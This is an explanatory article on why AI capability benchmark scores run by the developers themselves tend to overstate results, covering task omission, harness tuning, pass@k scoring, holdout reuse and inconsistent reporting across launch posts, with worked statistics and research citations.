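# Why self-run AI capability evaluations overstate results, and how to discount them

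## What a capability evaluation is, and what changes when one party runs it

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are usually tested with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments treat those scores as evidence of how capable it is. Usually the company that built the model also ran the test. A *self-run evaluation* is one that a single party designs, runs and scores while having a stake in the result.

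Every published score depends on a series of decisions about tasks, software and arithmetic. Most are small, and nearly all are defensible. How much a reader can trust the score depends on who makes these decisions and whether they already know how each option affects the result.

Suppose a university group collects 500 bug reports from public software projects. For each one, a model gets the project's code and has to fix the bug. A company ("the developer") is about to release a new model and wants a score on those 500 tasks for its launch post. This example resembles a real benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tests other companies' models.

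### Choosing the tasks

The university group picks the tasks before the new model exists, so it cannot see that model's scores, though it may well know how older models do. Even so, a developer can help build a test that its own models will take. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI and the SWE-bench project had human annotators screen the tasks for clear descriptions and correct tests. OpenAI released the result in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), and its own models later took the test.

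The developer then decides whether to run this benchmark, out of the many available, and which of its tasks to run or count. Those tasks are the *task subset*. Tasks are often left out for mundane reasons, such as software that will not start on the company's machines. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. A developer can know which way the omissions will push the score only if it chooses the subset after the first run.

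The bug reports and the fixes that programmers wrote for them are public, so a model trained on web data may have seen both. *Contamination* is exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers during training, and it allows a model to score by recall. The developer assembles the training data, so it is best placed to filter out the 500 tasks. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends such filtering in its guidelines for evaluators. A *held-out test* avoids most of the problem, because the developer cannot see the questions before scoring. The American standards agency NIST scheduled one to begin in summer 2026. According to NIST's *AITE FAQs*, developers submit their models, and NIST scores them on data that it withholds from them.

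### Building the harness

A language model only produces text. To repair software, it needs other software to show it the files, run its commands and return the results. The *harness* is everything around the model during a test: the prompt, the tools, the agent software that links one step to the next, the retries, and the token budget (roughly, how much text the model may read and write). "Scaffold" is a common term for some or all of this.

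The developer's engineers build the harness, largely by trial and error. *Elicitation* is their effort to get the model's best performance on a test. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists common techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line, and generating several candidate answers from which the harness picks the best. Elicitation is legitimate, because a model that misreads the format of its instructions will fail tasks it could do, and its score will understate its ability.

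Trial and error needs feedback, and in *unblinded harness design* the people tuning the harness can see the test scores their changes produce. Suppose an engineer tries twenty prompts on the 500 tasks, gets scores between 68% and 73%, and keeps the prompt that scored 73%. Nobody has lied and the model has not changed, but the published figure is the best of twenty scores on the same tasks used to choose the prompt. Choosing a prompt this way raises the published score even when all twenty are equally good.

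The usual precaution is to tune on some tasks and report results on others. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that elicitation can overestimate a model's abilities when the same tasks are used for both. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a rough split of two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. It lists failing to keep these sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

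On the imaginary benchmark, the split would leave 100 to 150 tasks for the reported score. But for a launch post, the developer needs a score on all 500 tasks that readers can compare with other companies' scores. To get one without tuning on the test tasks, it has to find or write similar tasks elsewhere and tune on those. Readers cannot tell whether it did this unless it says so. METR suggests that the developer's own staff compare scores on the two sets, because a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks may mean that they have fitted the harness to the tuning tasks.

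### Running, grading and adding up

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single attempt at each task gives a noisy result. The developer decides how many attempts to make, how much computing each may use, and what to do when a run crashes. It may make some of these decisions after seeing results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws of SWE-bench Verified, sketches an example from the weeks before a launch. A team plans ten runs, infrastructure problems spoil three, everyone else at the company is ready to release, and the team reports an average over five. Leaving out two of the seven good runs does little harm if nobody looked at the results before choosing the five.

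Evaluators also have to judge how to treat failures. METR's guidelines let them fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, and then rerun the task or even count it as a success, since such a failure isn't evidence about the model's ability. METR wrote the guidelines with dangerous abilities in mind, where a developer may prefer a low score, so it warns against using exclusions and reruns to lower the total. In a launch post, the developer has the opposite incentive and can use the same discretion to raise the total.

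A *grader* then decides whether each repair is right. The grader can be a test suite, a second model or a person, and coding benchmarks mostly use test suites. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a repair passes on SWE-bench Verified only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. A test suite may reject a sound repair because the tests require a particular file name, or accept a bad one because no test covers the part that is still broken.

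In the imaginary case, the university group wrote the tests without seeing the new model's scores. The developer's engineers see the scores, and they also read the records of individual attempts to check the grading. Reading these records is good practice, and Anthropic recommends it. But an engineer who reads only the records of failed attempts will find only the grading errors that lowered the model's score.

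The *scoring rule* sets what counts as a success and how successes add up. Suppose the model always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the remaining 200 on three attempts in ten. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, here 52% on average. *Pass@k* is the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five on each of the last 200 tasks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which brings pass@5 to 73%. A stricter rule, which Anthropic calls pass^k, counts only tasks that the model solves on all *k* attempts, which gives 40% for five attempts.

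Averaging pass@1 over five runs makes the score less noisy without raising it, whereas pass@5 credits the model with its best attempt at each task. A user who receives five repairs still has to work out which one is good. In a *majority vote*, the model answers many times and only its most common answer counts, so nobody needs the answer key to choose. This works better for short answers, such as numbers, than for code, because two repairs of the same bug rarely match line for line.

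The developer also chooses the scoring rule. If it chooses the rule after the attempts are finished, its staff can compute the total under each candidate rule before settling on one.

### The launch post and three kinds of gap

When the developer writes its launch post, its staff already know how the model scored on this benchmark and others, under each setting they tried. They choose which benchmarks and rival models to include in the chart and which details to put in a footnote, and these choices vary between developers. If the work were divided, the university group would choose the tasks without knowing the model, and an outside tester could set the harness and the scoring rule before testing it. When the developer does everything, someone who knows the score and wants it to be higher can make each decision from the task subset onward.

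The resulting figure can mislead in three ways:

- The *same-test gap* is the difference between a developer's score and an outsider's score on the same benchmark. Example: the developer reports 73% on the 500 tasks and an outside tester gets 66%.
- The *test-choice gap* is the difference between results on benchmarks the developer chose to report and on those it did not. Example: the new model beats its predecessor by eight points on the benchmarks in the launch post and by two on the ones the developer omitted.
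- The *score-to-ability gap* is the difference between a benchmark score, whoever measured it, and the real-world ability that people take it to show. Example: the model repairs 73% of the bugs in the benchmark, but programmers at a working company accept only 40% of its repairs.

Only the same-test gap and the test-choice gap concern who ran the test. The score-to-ability gap would remain even if a scrupulous outsider chose and ran every test. The International Network treats this gap as a question of validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure and whether results under test conditions carry over to real conditions.

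Contamination shows why the gaps need separate names. If the 500 tasks leaked into the training data, the developer and the outsider may both get 73%, which makes the same-test gap zero even though the score overstates how well the model handles new bugs. A large same-test gap also doesn't prove that the developer's number is the wrong one, since the outsider may have run the model badly.

### Why developers test their own models

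Outside testers can easily run a model badly. They often reach it through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI names bugs and instabilities at these providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, with newer models affected most. The developer knows which tools it trained the model to use and which settings suit it, so UK AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during a test. The International Network advises outside testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. This advice is sensible, but it makes later agreement less independent than it looks, because a tester who looks for bugs only until the scores match will tend to end up near the developer's figure.

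Developers also get the model first. They need scores while they are still building it, to see whether a change helped, and Anthropic says a hard test gives a team "a hill to climb". Outsiders get access later, if at all. Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), quotes testers who now get days with an unreleased model instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. Epoch AI has no results from the benchmarks it runs itself for models that companies keep for internal use.

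The late access is partly due to secrecy. An unreleased model is commercially sensitive, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, and a company has good reason to keep it from competitors until launch. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testers also need to protect their held-out questions, which a developer could record if the test runs on its servers.

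Cost and a lack of equipment also limit which evaluations outsiders can run. Long coding tasks use a lot of computing, and Epoch AI takes some results from other sources because running those benchmarks itself would be prohibitively expensive. To find out how dangerous its downloadable model gpt-oss could become if malicious users modified it, OpenAI retrained the model for the worst case and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments themselves.

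An outside tester may have interests of its own. Companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a tester who depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline and no payment depends on the findings. It also has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A tester who builds a reputation by catching exaggeration can be biased towards unfavourable results, because a large discrepancy with a company's claim attracts more attention than a result that confirms it.

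## Why choosing after seeing the results raises a score

Suppose an engineer tries *k* equally good prompts on the imaginary 500-task benchmark. Each measured score is μ + *e*, where μ is the average that any of the prompts would reach over endless repetitions and *e* is noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. An engineer who picks one prompt in advance and runs it once will report μ on average. An engineer who runs all *k* prompts and reports the highest score will report μ plus the largest of the *k* noise terms. That largest term is almost always positive, because it can be negative only if all *k* terms are negative. The chance of that is 1 in 32 for five prompts and about one in a million for twenty.

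If the noise is normal (bell-shaped) and independent from one prompt to the next, the expected excess is *s* times the average of the largest of *k* standard normal draws. That average is the integral over *x* of *x* · *k* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1), where φ is the normal density and Φ the chance of a draw below *x*. The factor *k* is there because any of the draws can be the largest, and Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) is the chance that the other *k* − 1 fall below *x*. The expected excess is 1.16*s* for five prompts, 1.54*s* for ten and 1.87*s* for twenty. If *s* is 2 points, the reported score is too high by 2.3, 3.1 and 3.7 points on average. Trying a hundred prompts would raise the excess only to 5.0 points, so the first few prompts account for much of it.

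Real prompts differ in quality, so the winning prompt tends to be better than average as well as luckier. Suppose the prompts' true averages also vary normally, with standard deviation *t*. The winner's expected inflation becomes *c* · *s*²/√(*s*² + *t*²), where *c* is the multiplier from before (1.87 for twenty prompts). If *s* and *t* are both 2 points, the best of twenty will score about 5.3 points above the average prompt. Half of that is real improvement and half is luck, so the published score overstates the tuned model's performance by about 2.6 points even though the tuning helped.

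### Which noise the selection acts on

The value of *s* is easy to get wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of a benchmark score as (Var(*x*) + E[σ²])/*n*, where *x* is the model's true success rate on a randomly drawn question, σ² is the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next, and *n* is the number of questions. Var(*x*) comes from which questions were drawn, since another 500 bug reports might have been easier. E[σ²] comes from differences between runs on the same questions.

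The imaginary model always passes 200 tasks, always fails 100, and has a 0.3 chance of passing each of the other 200, so Var(*x*) is 0.166 and E[σ²] is 0.084. Dividing each by 500 and taking the square root gives standard deviations of 1.8 points for the question draw and 1.3 points for the run. The combined standard deviation is 2.2 points.

An engineer who runs twenty prompts on the same 500 tasks and picks the best score benefits only from the run-to-run deviation of 1.3 points. If the tasks happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together, so easy tasks don't explain the winning prompt's lead. The best score is therefore too high by about 2.4 points, not the 4.2 that the full deviation of 2.2 points would suggest. Chance in which tasks were drawn still makes the score a poor guide to other bug reports, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and it equally affects an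 outside tester who uses the same tasks. The twenty prompts' scores of 68% to 73% are consistent with this explanation, since equally good prompts with a run-to-run deviation of 1.3 points would typically spread over about five points.

Repeated runs solve only part of the problem. Averaging five runs for each prompt cuts the run-to-run deviation from 1.3 points to 0.6, and the inflation from 2.4 points to 1.1. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also counts prompt formatting, settings and the method of extracting answers as sources of noise. One prompt may happen to suit these 500 tasks and no others. Only new tasks can reveal this, because the prompt will keep doing well on these 500 however many times it is run.

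Wang also measured how much of each kind of noise remains when two models answer the same questions. Run-to-run noise was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. In one pair of training runs that began from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from run-to-run variation in the answers. Two prompts for one model are probably at least as similar as two such training runs. If so, when an engineer runs each prompt only once, the difference between their scores is mostly run-to-run noise.

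### Leaving out tasks and counting attempts

Omitting tasks can change a score even without noise. Suppose a model solves 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70.0%, and the developer omits 23, as many as OpenAI omitted for two of its models. The score falls to 68.6% (327 of 477) if the model had solved all 23, and rises to 73.4% (350 of 477) if it had failed them all. If the tasks were omitted for reasons unrelated to whether the model solved them, it will have solved about 16 of the 23, and the score will typically move by less than half a point.

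So mainly someone who knows which tasks failed can exploit the range of nearly five points. This doesn't require deliberately picking failed tasks to remove. A team that looks for faulty tasks only among the failures will remove only failures, even if each removal is justified. Ten such removals give 350 out of 490, or 71.4%.

The number of attempts can matter far more. Two models can both score 30% on pass@1 but have very different pass@5 scores. If Model A has a 30% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If Model B always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is still 30%. Readers therefore need results for individual tasks to work out either score from the other.

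The standard way to estimate pass@*k* dates from HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark of 164 programming problems. Evaluators make *n* attempts at each task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for the task is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Three successes in ten attempts give a pass@5 of 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Evaluators then average over the tasks. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵. Over many tasks it comes out too low, because the observed rates miss the true ones in both directions and the errors stop cancelling once someone raises them to the fifth power.

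Pass@5 also involves choosing after seeing the results, once for every task. For Model A on 500 tasks, whole runs vary with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the best of five runs would score around 32%. Choosing the best of five attempts separately for each task gives 83%. A footnote with the phrase "best of five" could refer to either score. The second is much higher because choosing task by task keeps the good luck and discards the bad, which would mostly cancel out within a single run.

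### What psychologists learned about flexible choices

A developer that picks its prompt, task subset and scoring rule after seeing the results can combine several such choices. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) studied how a similar combination affects a psychology experiment in *False-Positive Psychology*. They use the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for defensible choices of method that a researcher can make after seeing results. They simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise, usually with 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one reasonable analysis found a "significant" effect at the 5% level. A researcher with one fixed analysis would find one 5% of the time.

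| What the researcher can decide after seeing the data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Whether to report one of two related outcomes, the other, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition | 7.7% |
| Whether to adjust for gender, and how | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and added observations | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, added observations and gender | 30.9% |
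| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher with all four choices open will, more often than not, find an effect that doesn't exist. Simmons and colleagues also produced a false effect with real people. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and reported that the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger, based on their dates of birth.

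These percentages don't transfer to benchmarks, because they are error rates for a yes-or-no verdict on a few dozen people, while a benchmark score is off by some number of points. But choices multiply in the same way. Five prompts, two ways of treating crashed runs and two ways of extracting the answer make twenty possible scores. Many of the twenty come from the same attempts, so they rise and fall together, which reduces the expected excess. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

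Simmons and colleagues attributed the problem to self-persuasion rather than dishonesty. Researchers want a significant result, often have several acceptable methods to choose from, and easily convince themselves that the convenient one is right. In roughly 30 psychology articles that used reaction times, the cut-off for a response that was "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some articles used other rules. A researcher can justify any of these choices because none is clearly wrong.

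Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a result can be biased without a second analysis. Researchers accused of trying many tests and reporting the best often answer, truthfully, that they ran only one. But if different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable test, their choice of test depended on the data, and the usual error rate no longer holds. One example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem about health care or about the military. A difference only among men would fit the theory, and so would a difference only among women. A researcher who looks at the data and then tests the pattern that stands out has used the data to choose that one test from the many available.

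A benchmark team can also inflate its score without comparing two scores and taking the better one. Suppose the team runs the model once and publishes the score if it is at least as high as expected. If the score is lower, someone looks for a bug, finds something worth fixing and reruns the test, and the team publishes the second score, whatever it is. Suppose also that the team's expectation was exactly right and the fix changes nothing. Half the time, the team publishes a second score, which is right on average. The other half, it publishes a first score that it kept because it was high, and those scores average 0.8*s* above the truth. The published score is therefore too high by 0.4*s* on average, or 0.8 points if *s* is 2.

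Gelman and Loken add that choosing after seeing the results would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurements were precise. A model that beats its predecessor by 20 points on 500 tasks is almost certainly better at those tasks, whatever choices the team made. A two-point lead could come from those choices alone.

The choice of scoring rule can change a result by far more than noise does. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people will share a social media post. If the task is to predict whether a post will get at least ten shares, accuracy is close to 100%, because very few posts get that many. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the same data and model specification explain only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who has seen both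 results may sincerely regard the first as the success and the second as a failed attempt.

### How reuse wears out a test set

The usual precaution is to score the finished model on a *holdout*, which is data kept out of the tuning. This works only if nothing about the model depends on the holdout. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a team breaks this condition once it changes its model because of an earlier holdout score. After that, the score can keep improving while the model's true performance stays the same.

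Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that this can raise a score even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels assigned at random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They then split the examples into a training half and a holdout half. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout but no better than chance on fresh data.

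They also built Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. When the training and holdout results roughly agree, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. This stopped the false improvement in the coin-flip experiment, and in a second experiment with a few informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

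In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants can submit repeatedly and see a score each time. They describe an attack in which the entrant submits random answers, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and then answers each question with the most common answer among those kept. After *k* submissions to a test with *n* questions, the resulting score exceeds the true accuracy by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*). Without feedback, picking the best of *k* fixed entries gives an error of order √((log *k*)/*n*), which is the best-of-*k* effect. Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 raises the first error tenfold and the second by about 60%.

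Their remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An attacker therefore can't see small lucky gains and build on them. A developer that runs a public benchmark on its own machines has no gatekeeper of either kind. After every run it sees the total and the result for each task, which is far more than a competition entrant learns.

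### The evidence that reuse does little harm

Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary practice, where the evidence is mostly reassuring. Blum and Hardt themselves found little overfitting in a real contest with 1,785 scored submissions. They suggest this is because people who use the holdout only to check whether a new version scores well above the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

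A larger test reduces this overstatement, because *s* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Model A's run-to-run deviation of 2 points on 500 tasks would be 0.2 points on 50,000. The highest score among twenty equally good configurations would then overstate their true score by only 0.4 points.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of reusing benchmarks. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

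Overfitting to the old images doesn't seem to explain the drop. If it did, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most past scores to learn from, but they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidates for the new test. Small differences in how people select test items were enough to move scores by more than ten points, even without test reuse.

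Collecting new images always leaves some doubt about whether they match the old ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided most of that doubt by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Each competition's test has a public part, on which entrants see their scores throughout, and a private part, on which they see their scores only at the end. The split is usually random, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it. Roelofs and colleagues found little or no sign of this. Among the top entries, the possible effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had a non-random split or a very small test, such as one with 209 public questions.

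These results weaken the idea that every heavily used benchmark has become unreliable, but they cover only some of the choices a self-run evaluation allows. Kaggle's entrants could not drop questions, change the scoring rule or count their best attempt, and they knew that a private test would decide the winner. Language model benchmarks can also be as small as the exceptions. HumanEval has 164 questions, and Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison of their scores to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

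In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, co-author of the Ladder paper, concludes from the image era that scores do not carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings carry over surprisingly well. Researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images meant to resemble ImageNet only in size, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, selection could inflate every score by a few points and still leave the comparison between models sound.

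Hardt doubts that language model rankings are as stable. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Many current benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the list can change the order at the top. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings of language models, even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agree more when every model first gets the same extra training for each benchmark.

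Inflated scores still rank models correctly only if the inflation is about the same for every model, and Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Suppose two models are equally capable and *s* = 2 points. If a developer reports the best of twenty configurations for its own model and a single run for its rival's, its model will lead by 3.7 points on average. Giving both models twenty tries would inflate both scores by an average of 3.7 points, so the expected lead would be zero.

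## Which tests, tasks and settings developers report

A developer comparing its model with a rival's can run the rival's model itself or copy a score that someone else published. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines which of the two developers do in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The reports date from 2020 to 2026 and are a random sample, stratified by year, of 64 reports linked from the documentation of a popular software library.

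In eight of the 40 reports, developers reran all comparison models under one setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu found neither a full rerun nor a copied score in the other ten. Only eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation. The 12 reports from 2025 and 2026 look slightly better on comparisons, since four had full reruns and five had copied scores, but only two included a third-party evaluation.

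A copied score may come from a different prompt, different tools or more attempts. Rerunning the rival model removes those differences, but the developer may tune its own model more carefully. A score copied from the rival developer's report at least reflects that developer's best effort. We therefore can't tell from these counts which side the comparisons favor. Türkoğlu asks only that developers rerun rival models where they can and say which scores they copied.

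Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately. A third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements, and no human has checked the result. The first two agreed on 82% to 93% of the reports across the three questions above. The sample leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and open models with no linked paper, which are probably the worst documented.

### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

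Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned when they announced 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) appeared for only one model. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics contest and appeared in 47% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 25% and the fifteenth in 16%.

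With so little overlap, a developer could leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly, and few readers would notice. But there are also innocent reasons for the variety. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them, and a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. Baack and colleagues also read only the launch announcements, so they would have missed any benchmark that a developer reported only in the longer model card.

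Developers also disagree about what the benchmarks measure. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only about 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues interpret this as developers using benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" more than as standard measurements. With such inconsistent labels, someone who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a programming test with a physics test.

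### Scores that nobody else has reported

Some launch posts include benchmarks that only the developer can run. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives three examples from coding:

- OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them.
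- Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal test of autonomous coding.
- Cursor, which sells a coding tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

A private benchmark's questions have the advantage of not being on the web, where a model could memorise them. But outsiders can't check whether the developer kept the questions out of training, or whether its engineers tuned the harness on them. They also can't judge whether a gain of 4.6 points is large relative to sampling error. If Expert-SWE has 100 tasks and OpenAI ran each model once, each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, as big as the gain. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would be about one point.

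Most public benchmark results don't come from the model's developer. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, and that party was usually an outsider, such as an organisation that runs a leaderboard. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks (those that test multi-step work with tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. OpenAI supplied 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5.

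These figures give an obscure leaderboard entry the same weight as the headline score in a launch post, so they understate the share of scores people read that come from developers. The collection is also incomplete because it depends on what volunteers contribute and what software can gather.

Few of the results come with enough detail to repeat the test. Of these results, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries included none. Some settings may be missing because whoever copied the scores into the collection left them out.

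Reuel and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the project's threshold of 5%. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The count doesn't allow for noise or show whether developers' scores tend to be higher, but it does show that readers can learn little from a benchmark's name about how someone ran it.

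### One benchmark, many setups

A single developer's scores on one benchmark can also be hard to compare. Anthropic changed how it ran SWE-bench Verified several times in little more than a year:

| Release | How Anthropic ran the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of the 500 tasks; a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks; no planning tool; reasoning off |
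| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the Claude 4 setup; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 runs |

OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini until it stopped reporting the benchmark, it always used 477 tasks, and it averaged four runs whenever it gave details. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3 and seems to have used every task.

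Some of these changes matter much more than others. For the imaginary model of the earlier sections, averaging 25 runs instead of 5 would only cut the run-to-run deviation from 0.6 points to 0.3. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem at length before it acts, can raise the score. Readers therefore can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new setting when they compare the published scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, since customers can turn reasoning on too. But the Opus 4.6 system card lists SWE-bench Verified scores for several models together, and only those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from matching setups.

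OpenAI has been less consistent in how it reports AIME scores. It reported o1's score by majority vote over 64 answers to each question and o3's by majority vote over 8. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped voting and given the model tools. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A vote over 8 answers, with ties broken at random, will be right 71% of the time, and a vote over 64 about 95%. If the wrong answer is the more common one, extra votes lower the chance of getting the question right. For a model that usually knows the answer, going from 64 votes to 8 lowers the expected score, so this change probably didn't inflate o3's result. The tools probably did raise GPT-5's score, and OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing its scores with and without tools.

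OpenAI reports many of its other results without giving the number of runs or explaining how it carried out the test. A careful reader can allow only for the changes that are well documented.

### What to ask about omitted tasks

Outside evaluators also leave out tasks, so OpenAI's omission of 23 isn't necessarily suspicious. Epoch AI doesn't sell any of the models it tests, so it has little reason to favour them, yet it omits 16 of the 500 tasks. According to its SWE-bench page, these don't run reliably on its machines, typically because a test needs internet access or the software versions conflict. Epoch AI calculated that leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

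An omission alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. Someone could use the range of nearly five points calculated earlier for 23 omissions mainly if they knew how the model did on the tasks before dropping them.

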